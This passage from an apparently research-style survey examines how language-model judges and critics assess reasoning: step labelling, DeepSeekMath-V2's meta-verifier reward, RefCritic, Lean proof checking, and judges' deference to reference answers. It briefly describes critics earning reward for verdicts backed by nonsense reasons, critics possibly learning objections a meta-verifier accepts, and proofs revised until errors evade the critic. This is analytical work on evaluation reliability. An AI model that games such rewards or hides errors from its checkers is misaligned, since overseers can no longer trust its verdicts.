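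The labels seem fairly reliable. Three annotators labelled the same 15 runs and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78), but only one person labelled each of the other runs. The labels also had a practical benefit. Pisupati and colleagues had a judge check a customer-support agent's steps and request one retry when it found an error. Showing the judge 20 spot-on critiques as examples slightly but significantly improved the agent's results. When the examples included critiques with poor reasoning or false alarms, the results did not improve significantly.

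### Right choice, wrong reason

Judges often compare two answers instead of criticizing one, and they can choose the better answer for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues argue that a judge's correct verdicts are less likely to carry over to other problems if we don't know what supposed error each verdict was based on.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested this on pairs of answers to the same question. One answer was correct, and GPT-4o had planted an error in the other, which could be an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an exaggerated claim or a missing condition. Seven judges each chose an answer and briefly explained their choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the explanations for 100 correct choices from each judge and concluded that 622 of the 700 (89%) identified the planted error.

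One person reviewed all 78 explanations that Claude had rejected and 42 of those it had accepted. The reviewer overturned 10 rejections and no acceptances, which would raise the total accepted to 632, or 90%. But the reviewer could see Claude's verdicts and may have been inclined to agree with them.

A rate of 90% is much higher than any in Counsel, but the task is easier because a judge who sees a correct answer next to the flawed one can find the error by comparing the two. On pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, the rate ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are too imprecise to rank the judges. Gemini's rate could plausibly be between 11% and 78%, and GPT-4o-mini's 75% is probably three explanations out of four.

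The check is also strict in that an explanation that identified a different error counted as a failure, even if that error was real. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model to check critiques, but only for whether they support the judge's verdict.

### Judging steps and finding the first error

A critic may correctly criticize a step that went wrong only because of an earlier mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how well judges assess an agent's steps and how well they find the first error. People labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). A neutral step, such as opening a valid link to a page that no longer exists, is reasonable but makes little progress. As in Hard2Verify, a step that depends on an earlier error also counts as wrong until the agent corrects that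 error.

Gemini 3 Flash in its "thinking" mode was the best of 20 judges. It matched the annotators' labels on 81.6% of steps, but identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. Fan and colleagues suggest that an early mistake causes a series of later ones, which are easier to notice than to trace to their source.

This is plausible, but the gap alone is weak evidence for it, because mistakes about single steps add up over a run of steps, as they did in BIG-Bench Mistake. A judge with an independent 81.6% chance of being right about each step would judge four steps all correctly only 44% of the time. Gemini did better than 44% partly because mixing up neutral and helpful steps doesn't change which step it picks as the first error.

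The 81.6% is also less impressive given that a judge that labelled every step helpful would match roughly 60% of the labels, going by the dataset's statistics. Seven of the 20 judges scored below 60%. Even the best judges tended to rate steps too highly, and they had the most trouble recognizing neutral steps.

The labels may favour models slightly, because annotators could see the labels that three models had given. When other people labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels, they agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps. Two annotators in the main study had agreed on 89%.

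Even imperfect step labels can help a judge choose between answers. Fan and colleagues had judges pick one of eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a test that requires web research. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode picked a correct attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. The percentages imply a test of 53 questions, so the improvement was four questions.

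## DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to check the critiques

Checking critiques by hand, as people did for Counsel, is far too slow for training a critic. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many critiques, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. The easiest reward to automate depends only on whether the critic's verdict matches a known one, so a critic can earn full reward even when its reasons are nonsense.

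*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a real example. The problem is to count the triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The right answer is 48, but a model had answered 54. An untrained critic correctly judged this answer incorrect, but in its written feedback it recalculated the count as 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and concluded that the answer was right.

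Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to prevent this by rewarding the reasons as well. Their model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes and judges proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They trained its critic as follows:

1. They collected 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and other contests and had a model write proofs.
2. Experts marked a sample of the proofs 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (a fatal error or serious gap).
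3. The team trained a critic to describe a proof's problems and then give a mark. Its reward was R_format · R_score. R_format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 if not. R_score is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the critic's mark and s is the expert's.
4. Experts rated the critiques themselves, also as 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give the same ratings as the experts.
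6. They trained the critic again with the reward R = R_format · R_score · R_meta, where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating.

A critique gets a rating of 0 if every flaw it describes is invented, and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the flaws are real, the wording is accurate and the mark fits the flaws.

### An invented flaw before and after

Here is an invented proof that n² + n is even for every positive whole number n: "1² + 1 = 2, 2² + 2 = 6 and 3² + 3 = 12. These are all even, so n² + n is always even." The claim is true, but an expert would mark the proof 0 because three examples don't establish a general rule. The table shows the rewards for four possible critiques, all with the correct layout.

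| Critique | Critic's mark | Reward without R_meta | R_meta | Reward with R_meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples don't prove the claim for every n | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3² + 3 is 11, not 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both objections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No problems found | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without R_meta, a critique that makes only the false objection about 3² + 3 gets the same reward as one that makes only the correct objection. R_meta reduces the first critique's reward to zero and halves the reward of a critique that makes both objections.

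The last row shows a limitation of the rating. The instructions tell the meta-verifier to accept a critique that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors, so only R_score penalizes a missed flaw. Suppose an expert has marked a proof 0.5, and the critic is uncertain about the proof but can't identify a flaw. Giving the proof full marks earns 0.5, while giving it the right mark with an invented flaw earns 0. The new reward therefore discourages invented flaws but also encourages lenient marks when the critic is uncertain.

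The meta-verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also checks for missed errors, by comparing each critique with errors that experts have labelled. This check is more complete but needs a list of errors for every proof. DeepSeek's meta-verifier needs only the problem, the proof and the critique, so it works on new proofs.

On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's marks stayed as accurate as before. A test that compared only the marks would have missed the improvement. However, the meta-verifier that gave these ratings had also supplied the reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write objections that the meta-verifier accepts, such as ones too vague to refute. Shao and colleagues don't report expert ratings of the critiques before and after the change, which would be much better evidence.

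DeepSeekMath-V2 used similar rewards to train the proof-writing model to assess its own work more honestly. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, the model tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. The new reward was 0.76 times the proof's mark plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which was again R_score · R_meta. If the proof deserves 0, the model gets 0.24 for assessing it accurately and 0 for calling it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1, so the model still gains most by fixing its mistakes.

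### Labelling new proofs without people

As the model improved, it wrote proofs with subtler errors, and the critic needed new training examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the marking with three settings, n, m and k:

1. The critic writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
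3. The procedure looks at the critiques that gave the lowest mark. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that mark.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Six critiques find nothing wrong and two give the proof 0. If each of those two is confirmed by at least three of its five checks, the proof gets 0. If only one of the two is confirmed, the proof gets no automatic mark.

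This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic marks agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

DeepSeekMath-V2 justifies the procedure by arguing that checking an objection is easier than finding a flaw. This fits Arkoudas and Batzoglou's results on isolated inferences. The argument is less convincing when the objection is that a lemma fails in some unusual case, because checking that objection may take as much understanding as finding it did.

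### Why 64 critiques find more than one

If a critique has a 5% chance of finding a real flaw, the probability that at least one of 64 independent critiques finds it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. As with Hard2Verify, a majority vote would discard such a rare objection.

The same calculation applies to invented flaws. If each critique of a sound proof has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw, about 96% of sound proofs will receive at least one false objection. With a 1% chance, 47% still would. Running more critiques without checking them therefore can't separate flawed proofs from sound ones in this example.

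The next table adds meta-verification, assuming that it confirms 90% of real flaws and 10% of invented ones. For flawed proofs, the table counts only objections that name the real flaw.

| Rule for rejecting a proof | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A single critique objects | 5% | 5% |
| Any of 64 critiques objects | 96% | 96% |
| At least one objection is confirmed | 95% | 27% |
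| At least two objections are confirmed | 79% | 4% |

Requiring two confirmed objections catches fewer flawed proofs but avoids most false alarms. Under DeepSeek's procedure, the 16% of flawed proofs and 23% of sound ones with exactly one confirmed objection would get no automatic mark.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025) tested the simpler policy of rejecting a proof after any objection. The most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad solutions, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs passed from 92% to 85%. Majority voting barely changed the results.

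Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the critic invents flaws. Huang and colleagues reviewed objections to proofs that the dataset listed as correct. Of 20 objections from the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. Of 10 from Gemini 3 Pro, 2 were nonsense and 8 identified critical errors that the dataset's annotators had missed. The samples are small and the team was evaluating its own method, but the difference between the models is large. Some apparent false alarms by strong critics evidently result from mistakes in the labels.

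Repeating the critiques also takes a lot of compute. In its most intensive search, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs of a problem and writes 64 critiques of each, for a total of 4,096 critiques before it revises any proof.

### Flaws that every critique misses

The 96% figure depends on the critiques being independent, and critiques by the same model are not. Suppose each critique has a 10% chance of catching each of half the flaws and no chance of catching the rest. The average chance per critique is still 5%, but 64 critiques will catch only about 50% of the flaws, because they will find nearly all of the first half and none of the second. Even thousands more critiques wouldn't find the remaining flaws.

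Different models can share blind spots too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimated the number of effectively independent votes as

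k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. The task is much simpler than judging proofs, and people often disagreed about the answers themselves, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, 64 critiques by one model are unlikely to be more independent than nine by different models.

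Barkallah and colleagues found clearer evidence in mathematics. They collected 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed 109 errors. Direct judging with GPT-5.4 mini still missed about 40% of these errors after eight runs, and so did their method of checking proofs in blocks. On their smaller set of research-level proofs, repeating direct judging with GPT-5.5 found almost no additional errors, while repeating the block checks raised the share found from 66% to 71%.

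A meta-verifier can't catch a flaw that no critique mentions. It can also wrongly confirm an invented flaw if it shares the critic's misunderstanding. This is a particular risk for DeepSeek's final critic, which learned both to write critiques and to check them. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey of models that judge other judgements, also list shared biases as an unsolved problem.

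Revising a proof after critiques can make the critic's blind spots more dangerous. DeepSeekMath-V2 rewrites its most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passes all 64 critiques. A revised proof can pass because the error is fixed or because the error is harder for the critic to see. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes the second outcome in a similar system, whose judge came to accept deeply flawed proofs almost completely. The paper suggests that repeated revision caused this, much as training can teach a model to exploit a faulty reward.

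Experts read DeepSeekMath-V2's best proofs for 24 problems from three contests and judged that it had fully solved 20, including five of the six at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs of those 20 had passed all 64 critiques. On the other four, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the method works on contest problems, though 24 problems are too few to rule out occasional shared blind spots.

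### RefCritic: rewarding a critique that helps

Another way to reward reasons is to test whether a critique helps a model improve its solution. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a critic to imitate about 10,000 critiques by a larger model. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, this training raised the accuracy of a Qwen critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. But one round of criticism and revision raised the share of correct answers only to 15.0%, from 14.4% without a critique. They found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning and its advice was often vague.

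They then trained the critic with reinforcement learning, using the sum of two rewards. The first is 1 for a correct verdict. The second applies when the critic correctly labels a solution as wrong. Another model then uses the critique to revise the solution several times, and the reward is λ times the share of revisions that reach the reference answer. If λ is 1 and three of eight revisions succeed, the total reward is 1.375.

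A critique that invents a flaw can still get a reward of 1 under this formula, because a useless critique loses only the bonus. DeepSeek's formula multiplies the terms, so a rating of 0 makes the whole reward 0. A critique that invents a flaw could even get RefCritic's bonus if it leads the model to start again and solve the problem correctly, and so could one that simply gives the solution. Tang and colleagues removed training examples that risked revealing the solution, but the reward doesn't penalize critiques that reveal it.

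After the full training, the share of correct answers on the AIME problems rose to 21.2%. The same amount of training on verdicts alone produced 19.6%, so most of the gain didn't require the second reward. Better verdicts help because the model revises more of its wrong solutions and leaves more of its correct ones alone. For a stronger starting model, adding the second reward after training on verdicts raised the score by 1.2 points on the 2025 contest but lowered it by 0.7 points on the 2024 contest.

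RefCritic improved at finding errors without training on labelled steps. The version built on the stronger model averaged 77.1 on ProcessBench, up from 68.8 for that model before training. But RefCritic's second reward needs a reference answer to compare with the revisions, and the team removed proof problems from the training data. DeepSeek's method works on proofs because it judges whether an objection is true rather than whether the objection leads to a known answer.

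### What Lean checks and what it leaves unchecked

When someone writes a proof in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every inference, so no critic has to judge the individual steps. Until recently, formalizing a proof took a lot of human work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took around 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

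The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, is the most striking example. The number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, it came with a four-page note but no paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They had confirmed four things:

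1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid according to Lean's kernel and several independent checkers.

The independent checkers guard against bugs in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that people found a number of such bugs in 2026, as AI models became very good at looking for them. He therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

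Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, and nobody could prove this version in Lean. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

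Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't state its main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code, and Xena reports this problem for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

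Judges are therefore still useful for comparing statements. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 197 pairs of informal and formal statements, with the definitions needed to understand them. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, correctly judged whether the statements matched for 82.7% of the pairs. Calling every pair a mismatch would have scored 56%. The test may favour OpenAI's models, because another of them, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference labels and a person reviewed only the cases it was unsure about.

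A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that a written explanation of the same theorem is sound, because the explanation could use a different argument or contain a false step. The Lean and Mathlib communities are still waiting for mathematicians to explain the new ideas in the Riemann proof, and those explanations will need checking too. *FaithSieve* (2026) does part of this kind of checking by translating individual steps of a written proof into Lean. A successful check is strong evidence only if the Lean statement matches the original step, since the translation may drop an assumption or weaken the conclusion.

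## A physics study: what happens when the judge is shown the answer

Few explanations come with a Lean proof, but most benchmark questions have a reference answer. Researchers often show this answer to the judge, as Gu and colleagues did with Digital Socrates. It might help the judge check the reasoning, or it might only reveal whether the conclusion is right. Yeadon and colleagues designed their physics study to separate these two effects.

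Their questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. They kept 79 physics questions that had no images, had an exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each answered every question in numbered steps. This gave 237 solutions, 65% of which had the right answer. The flaws in the solutions are ones that strong models make on their own, since nobody planted errors.

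### Labelling the first false step

Each solution has two labels, one for whether its answer is right and one for the first step that contains a false claim. A false claim counts even if the model later corrects it or never uses it. Abandoning an approach is not an error, but a wrong equation written while trying it is.

The annotators' instructions include a problem in which a body falls from height R. Step 2 of a solution gives the height as 2R, and the later steps use 2R consistently. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final number. The instructions label step 2, where the first error occurs. Labeling the first error spares annotators from deciding which error mattered most, but a judge that reports only the error in step 7 gets no credit for localization.

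Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two models labelled all 237 through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it and Claude replied. Claude then read a label that GPT-5.5 had produced on its own and gave a final verdict. The lead author combined the two sets of labels and settled disagreements without seeing which source each label came from.

People and models agreed on whether the answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions that both had labelled, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% expected by chance. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step 43% of the time and disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning. First errors in hard physics are evidently much less clear-cut than those in BIG-Bench Mistake,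 so a judge's answer may be defensible even when it misses the labelled step.

### From no answer to a certified answer

Eight models acted as judges, ranging from fairly weak ones, such as Qwen3-32B, to Anthropic's Fable 5. Each judge had to decide whether a solution contained an error, name the first false step and give a one-sentence reason. The table shows their average scores under different conditions.

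| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Exact localization |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Whole solution, no answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Whole solution and an "unverified" answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Whole solution and a certified answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| No answer at first, then the certified answer and a chance to revise | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Judges saw the same correct answer whether it was described as "unverified" or certified. With the certified answer, the team also warned them that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. Judging one step at a time did worst, partly because false alarms accumulate over a long solution, as they did in BIG-Bench Mistake.

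Showing judges the certified answer raised their balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but this overstates how much better they became at checking reasoning. Exact localization rose only from 0.261 to 0.379, so judges that knew the right answer still failed to name the labelled step in more than 60% of flawed solutions. They missed fewer errors entirely (17% instead of 38%), but more often blamed a step after the first error (35% instead of 21%). We would expect this if they worked backwards from a conclusion they knew to be wrong, though the experiment can't confirm that they did.

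However, seeing the answer did help judges find errors. A judge that flags more solutions will also flag the right step by chance more often, so Yeadon and colleagues calculated (L − C) / (1 − C), where L is the localization score and C is the score the judge would get by placing the same number of flags at random. This corrected score rose from 0.20 to 0.31. On the 19 solutions for which the people, the models and the final label all picked the same step, uncorrected localization rose from 0.382 to 0.632, though these solutions probably contain the clearest errors.

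### Where the improvement came from

Yeadon and colleagues then split the flawed solutions into those with a wrong answer and those with a right one. The rates in the first two rows are calculated from the averages they report.

| | No answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| 83 solutions with a wrong answer: flagged | about 0.65 | about 0.95 |
| 24 solutions with a right answer and an error: flagged | 0.52 | 0.44 |
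| 130 sound solutions: passed | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Detection rose by 0.299 on the solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 solutions that had a right answer but contained an error, it changed by −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to +0.030. That interval includes zero, so seeing the answer may not have made judges worse at catching these errors, but there is no sign that it made them better.

Showing judges the answer also nearly erased the gap between weak and strong ones on solutions with wrong answers, since even a weak model can compare two numbers. Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of these solutions and Fable 5 flagged 99%, although without the answer Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance overall.

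Judges who saw the certified answer after giving a first verdict showed the same pattern. They then flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18% of the right-answer solutions whose errors they had missed. They also withdrew a larger share of their flags than judges who reconsidered without seeing the answer. The difference was 41 percentage points on sound solutions, where withdrawing was right, and 19 points on flawed solutions with a right answer, where it was a mistake.

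An answer check would have even higher balanced accuracy. It would flag 83 of the 107 flawed solutions (0.776) with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888. More generally, if every sound solution has a right answer, the check's balanced accuracy is 1 − c/2, where c is the share of flawed solutions that end in a right answer.

Judges given the certified answer scored 0.796 on average. They had what they needed to run the check themselves, but they wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound solutions. An evaluator who has a reliable answer key and doesn't need to locate the errors would do better to run the check directly than to use the average judge.

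Fable 5 was the best judge when the answer wasn't shown. It flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.844. The answer check scored higher, but it needs an answer key. The reported rates also imply that Fable 5 caught roughly a third to a half of the 24 errors in solutions with right answers, all of which the answer check misses.

### Changing only the answer

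Solutions with right and wrong answers differ in other ways, so these comparisons can't prove that the answer itself changed the judges' verdicts. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution the same and swapped the certified answer for a false one.

The first swap replaces the correct answer shown to the judge with the wrong answer that a flawed solution reached. In the train example, if a solution ended with 80 × 1.5 = 130, the team would tell the judge that the correct answer is 130 instead of 120. Across 82 real solutions and seven judges, the share of solutions that judges flagged was 0.659 lower with this false answer than with the true one, and 0.389 lower than with no answer.

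The judges even passed solutions in which they had already found an error. In 177 cases, a judge had named the exact first error without seeing any answer. The judge passed the solution in 2 of these cases when shown the true answer and in 98 when shown the false matching answer.

In the second swap, the judge sees a sound solution with a false reference answer. For example, the solution might correctly reach 120 km while the judge is shown 130 km as the correct answer. The false answers came from other models' attempts at the same question. Across 50 sound solutions, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. Of the 199 new flags, 165 (83%) were for a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

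The judges gave a reason for each flag, so they were writing short critiques of errors that weren't there. This was partly reasonable, because if the certified answer were correct, at least one step would have to be wrong, and the judges had to name one. But a careful critic could have reported that the conclusion conflicted with the answer and that it couldn't find the faulty step.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, no answer | Change in flags, false answer matches flawed solution | Change in flags, false answer contradicts sound solution |
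|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.844 | −0.79 | +0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | −0.72 | +0.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | −0.79 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.595 | −0.82 | +0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.540 | −0.74 | +0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.528 | −0.56 | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.525 | −0.20 | +0.21 |

Both changes are relative to the true certified answer. The best judges were no more resistant to the false answer than most of the others. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions in the first swap when it saw no answer, but 19% when it saw the false one. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed least, but only because it flagged about 95% of all solutions even without an answer.

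Judges of mathematical reasoning also rely heavily on the conclusion. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) examines a score meant to credit a model only when both its answer and its reasoning are right. The researchers inserted errors into solutions, and the judges hardly reacted to errors that left the final answer correct. Two of the judges rejected most solutions in which only the final answer had changed. Both were more likely to accept solutions in which the wrong value also ran through the reasoning, so that it agreed with the answer, even though these contained more false mathematics. One judge accepted 25% of them and the other 54%.

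### Whether the judges were wrong to trust the answer

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the answer can be rational. Of the 237 solutions, 107 (45%) contain an error, including all 83 with a wrong answer but only 24 of the 154 (16%) with a right one. A judge shown that the answer is right should therefore treat an error in the reasoning as much less likely.

Dropping even a specific objection can make sense. When not shown the answer, the average judge flagged about 12 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers and about 45 of the 130 sound ones. Only about one in five of its flags on right-answer solutions was therefore correct, and withdrawing many of them would be reasonable given that rate. The argument is weaker for Fable 5, which flagged only five sound solutions, so more than half of its flags on right-answer solutions were probably correct.

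The reply also doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know about the reasoning. Anyone with the key can already check the answer, so a judge is useful only for what it adds to that check. Following the key is sensible only when the key is correct, and even then a judge that follows it closely adds little.

### How much the study can show

The finding on flawed solutions with right answers is the least certain because there are only 24 of them. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't change the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions.

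One of these two questions is whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but it argued this from a decrease in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question is how many values in a list are below 14. The model gave the right total but wrongly claimed that two of the values were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both count toward the total.

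The eight judges flagged these two solutions in 14 of 16 verdicts when they did not see the answer and in 9 of 16 when they did. That drop is worrying, but it comes from only two solutions. An evaluator who cares only about whether the answer is well supported might be happy for the judge to pass most of the other 22.

The labels for these cases are also less certain than the rest. The author had to settle 16 of the 24. The people and models who made the labels could see the reference answer, so they too may have overlooked errors in solutions that reached the correct answer.

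The swaps are much stronger evidence, because the reasoning stays the same between conditions and the main comparison depends mostly on whether a solution's final answer is right, which the labellers rarely disagreed about. The second swap does assume that the sound solutions contain no errors that everyone missed. Because the swaps use deliberately false answers, they measure how much judges depend on the answer they are shown, not how well they do with a reliable answer key.

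### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys can also be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 wrong keys among the 99 HLE questions they reviewed closely, and corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they kept. An answer check using the original key would therefore have compared 42 of the 237 solutions with a wrong answer.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions only fixed the reference solution or the notation. One physics answer was wrong because the reference solution confused several energies and gave a negative value for one that should be positive. On text-only items where the team had changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Models helped find and repair the faulty items, so the new answers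 may slightly favour what models tend to write, but much of the original failure evidently came from errors in the benchmark.

A faulty answer key can have the same effect as either swap. If a model has memorised the key's wrong answer, or makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, a judge shown the key will be inclined to pass the bad reasoning. If the model solves the problem correctly, the judge will be inclined to invent an error. The second case may well be more common with strong models, and it would put objections to correct steps into a critic's training data.

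Answer keys can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) studied open-ended factual questions and found that grading by reference answers wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers, and wrongly accepted 5. A match with the key was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

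### Other tests with and without the answer

An earlier study from Durham tested false solutions on much easier physics. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. The error in the judges' average mark was 12.7% of the available marks when they saw no solution, 8.3% when they saw the official solution and 31.6% when they saw a false one. Some false solutions had the wrong sign or were out by a factor of ten, and many correct answers got almost no marks because they didn't match the false solution.

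The marking instructions partly explain this. The team told the judges to be strict and to compare each answer with the supplied solution, so a judge that deferred to a false solution was also following its instructions. Most questions were worth only one or two marks, which left little room to give credit for good reasoning that led to an unexpected answer.

Judges don't always defer to a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with other names or terms and instructed judges to grade by the new ones. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the original references in 98.5% of its verdicts but followed randomly chosen replacements in 49.8%. Judges often rejected an answer that matched the new reference because they would have answered the question differently. When the replacement was the answer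 the judge would have given, this problem almost disappeared.

This finding is fairly consistent with the physics results, though it seems to contradict them. A judge can detect an absurd reference when it can answer a simple factual question itself, but it usually can't answer an HLE question reliably. Newer models may also follow references more closely. GPT-5 followed the random replacements in 95.3% of its verdicts on the same science questions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues count this as success, which is appropriate for a judge that grades against an answer key, but it would be a weakness in a judge meant to check the reasoning independently.

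Even the correct answer may not help a judge check individual steps. Ling and colleagues had four models look for faulty steps in PRMBench, a collection whose errors include redundant steps, invalid deductions and missing conditions. Showing the models the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. Averaged over the three kinds of error, each model's accuracy at finding the first faulty step changed by about one point. The gains that Yeadon and colleagues found on solutions with wrong answers don't necessarily extend to errors like these.

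A full reference solution gives a judge more information than a bare answer, but some judges can't use it. Grayzel found that a reference proof helped small models keep up with large ones. But Ospanov and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B graded olympiad proofs less accurately when given a reference solution and marking scheme. The small models often failed to follow the solution and invented content instead.

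A reference answer can also make judges agree more without making them more accurate. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three language models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.77 to 0.47 when the researchers withheld the reference answer. Human examiners, who had the reference answer, reached only 0.36. Judges that rely on the same text tend to agree even if it is a poor guide, so the models' alpha of 0.77 doesn't show that they graded better.

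A reference works best when only one answer is right, or when the judge can tell that a different answer is just as good. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer but did harm on news summaries, which can be good in many ways. Showing judges the original article made their objections more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary beside it removed 82% of that gain.

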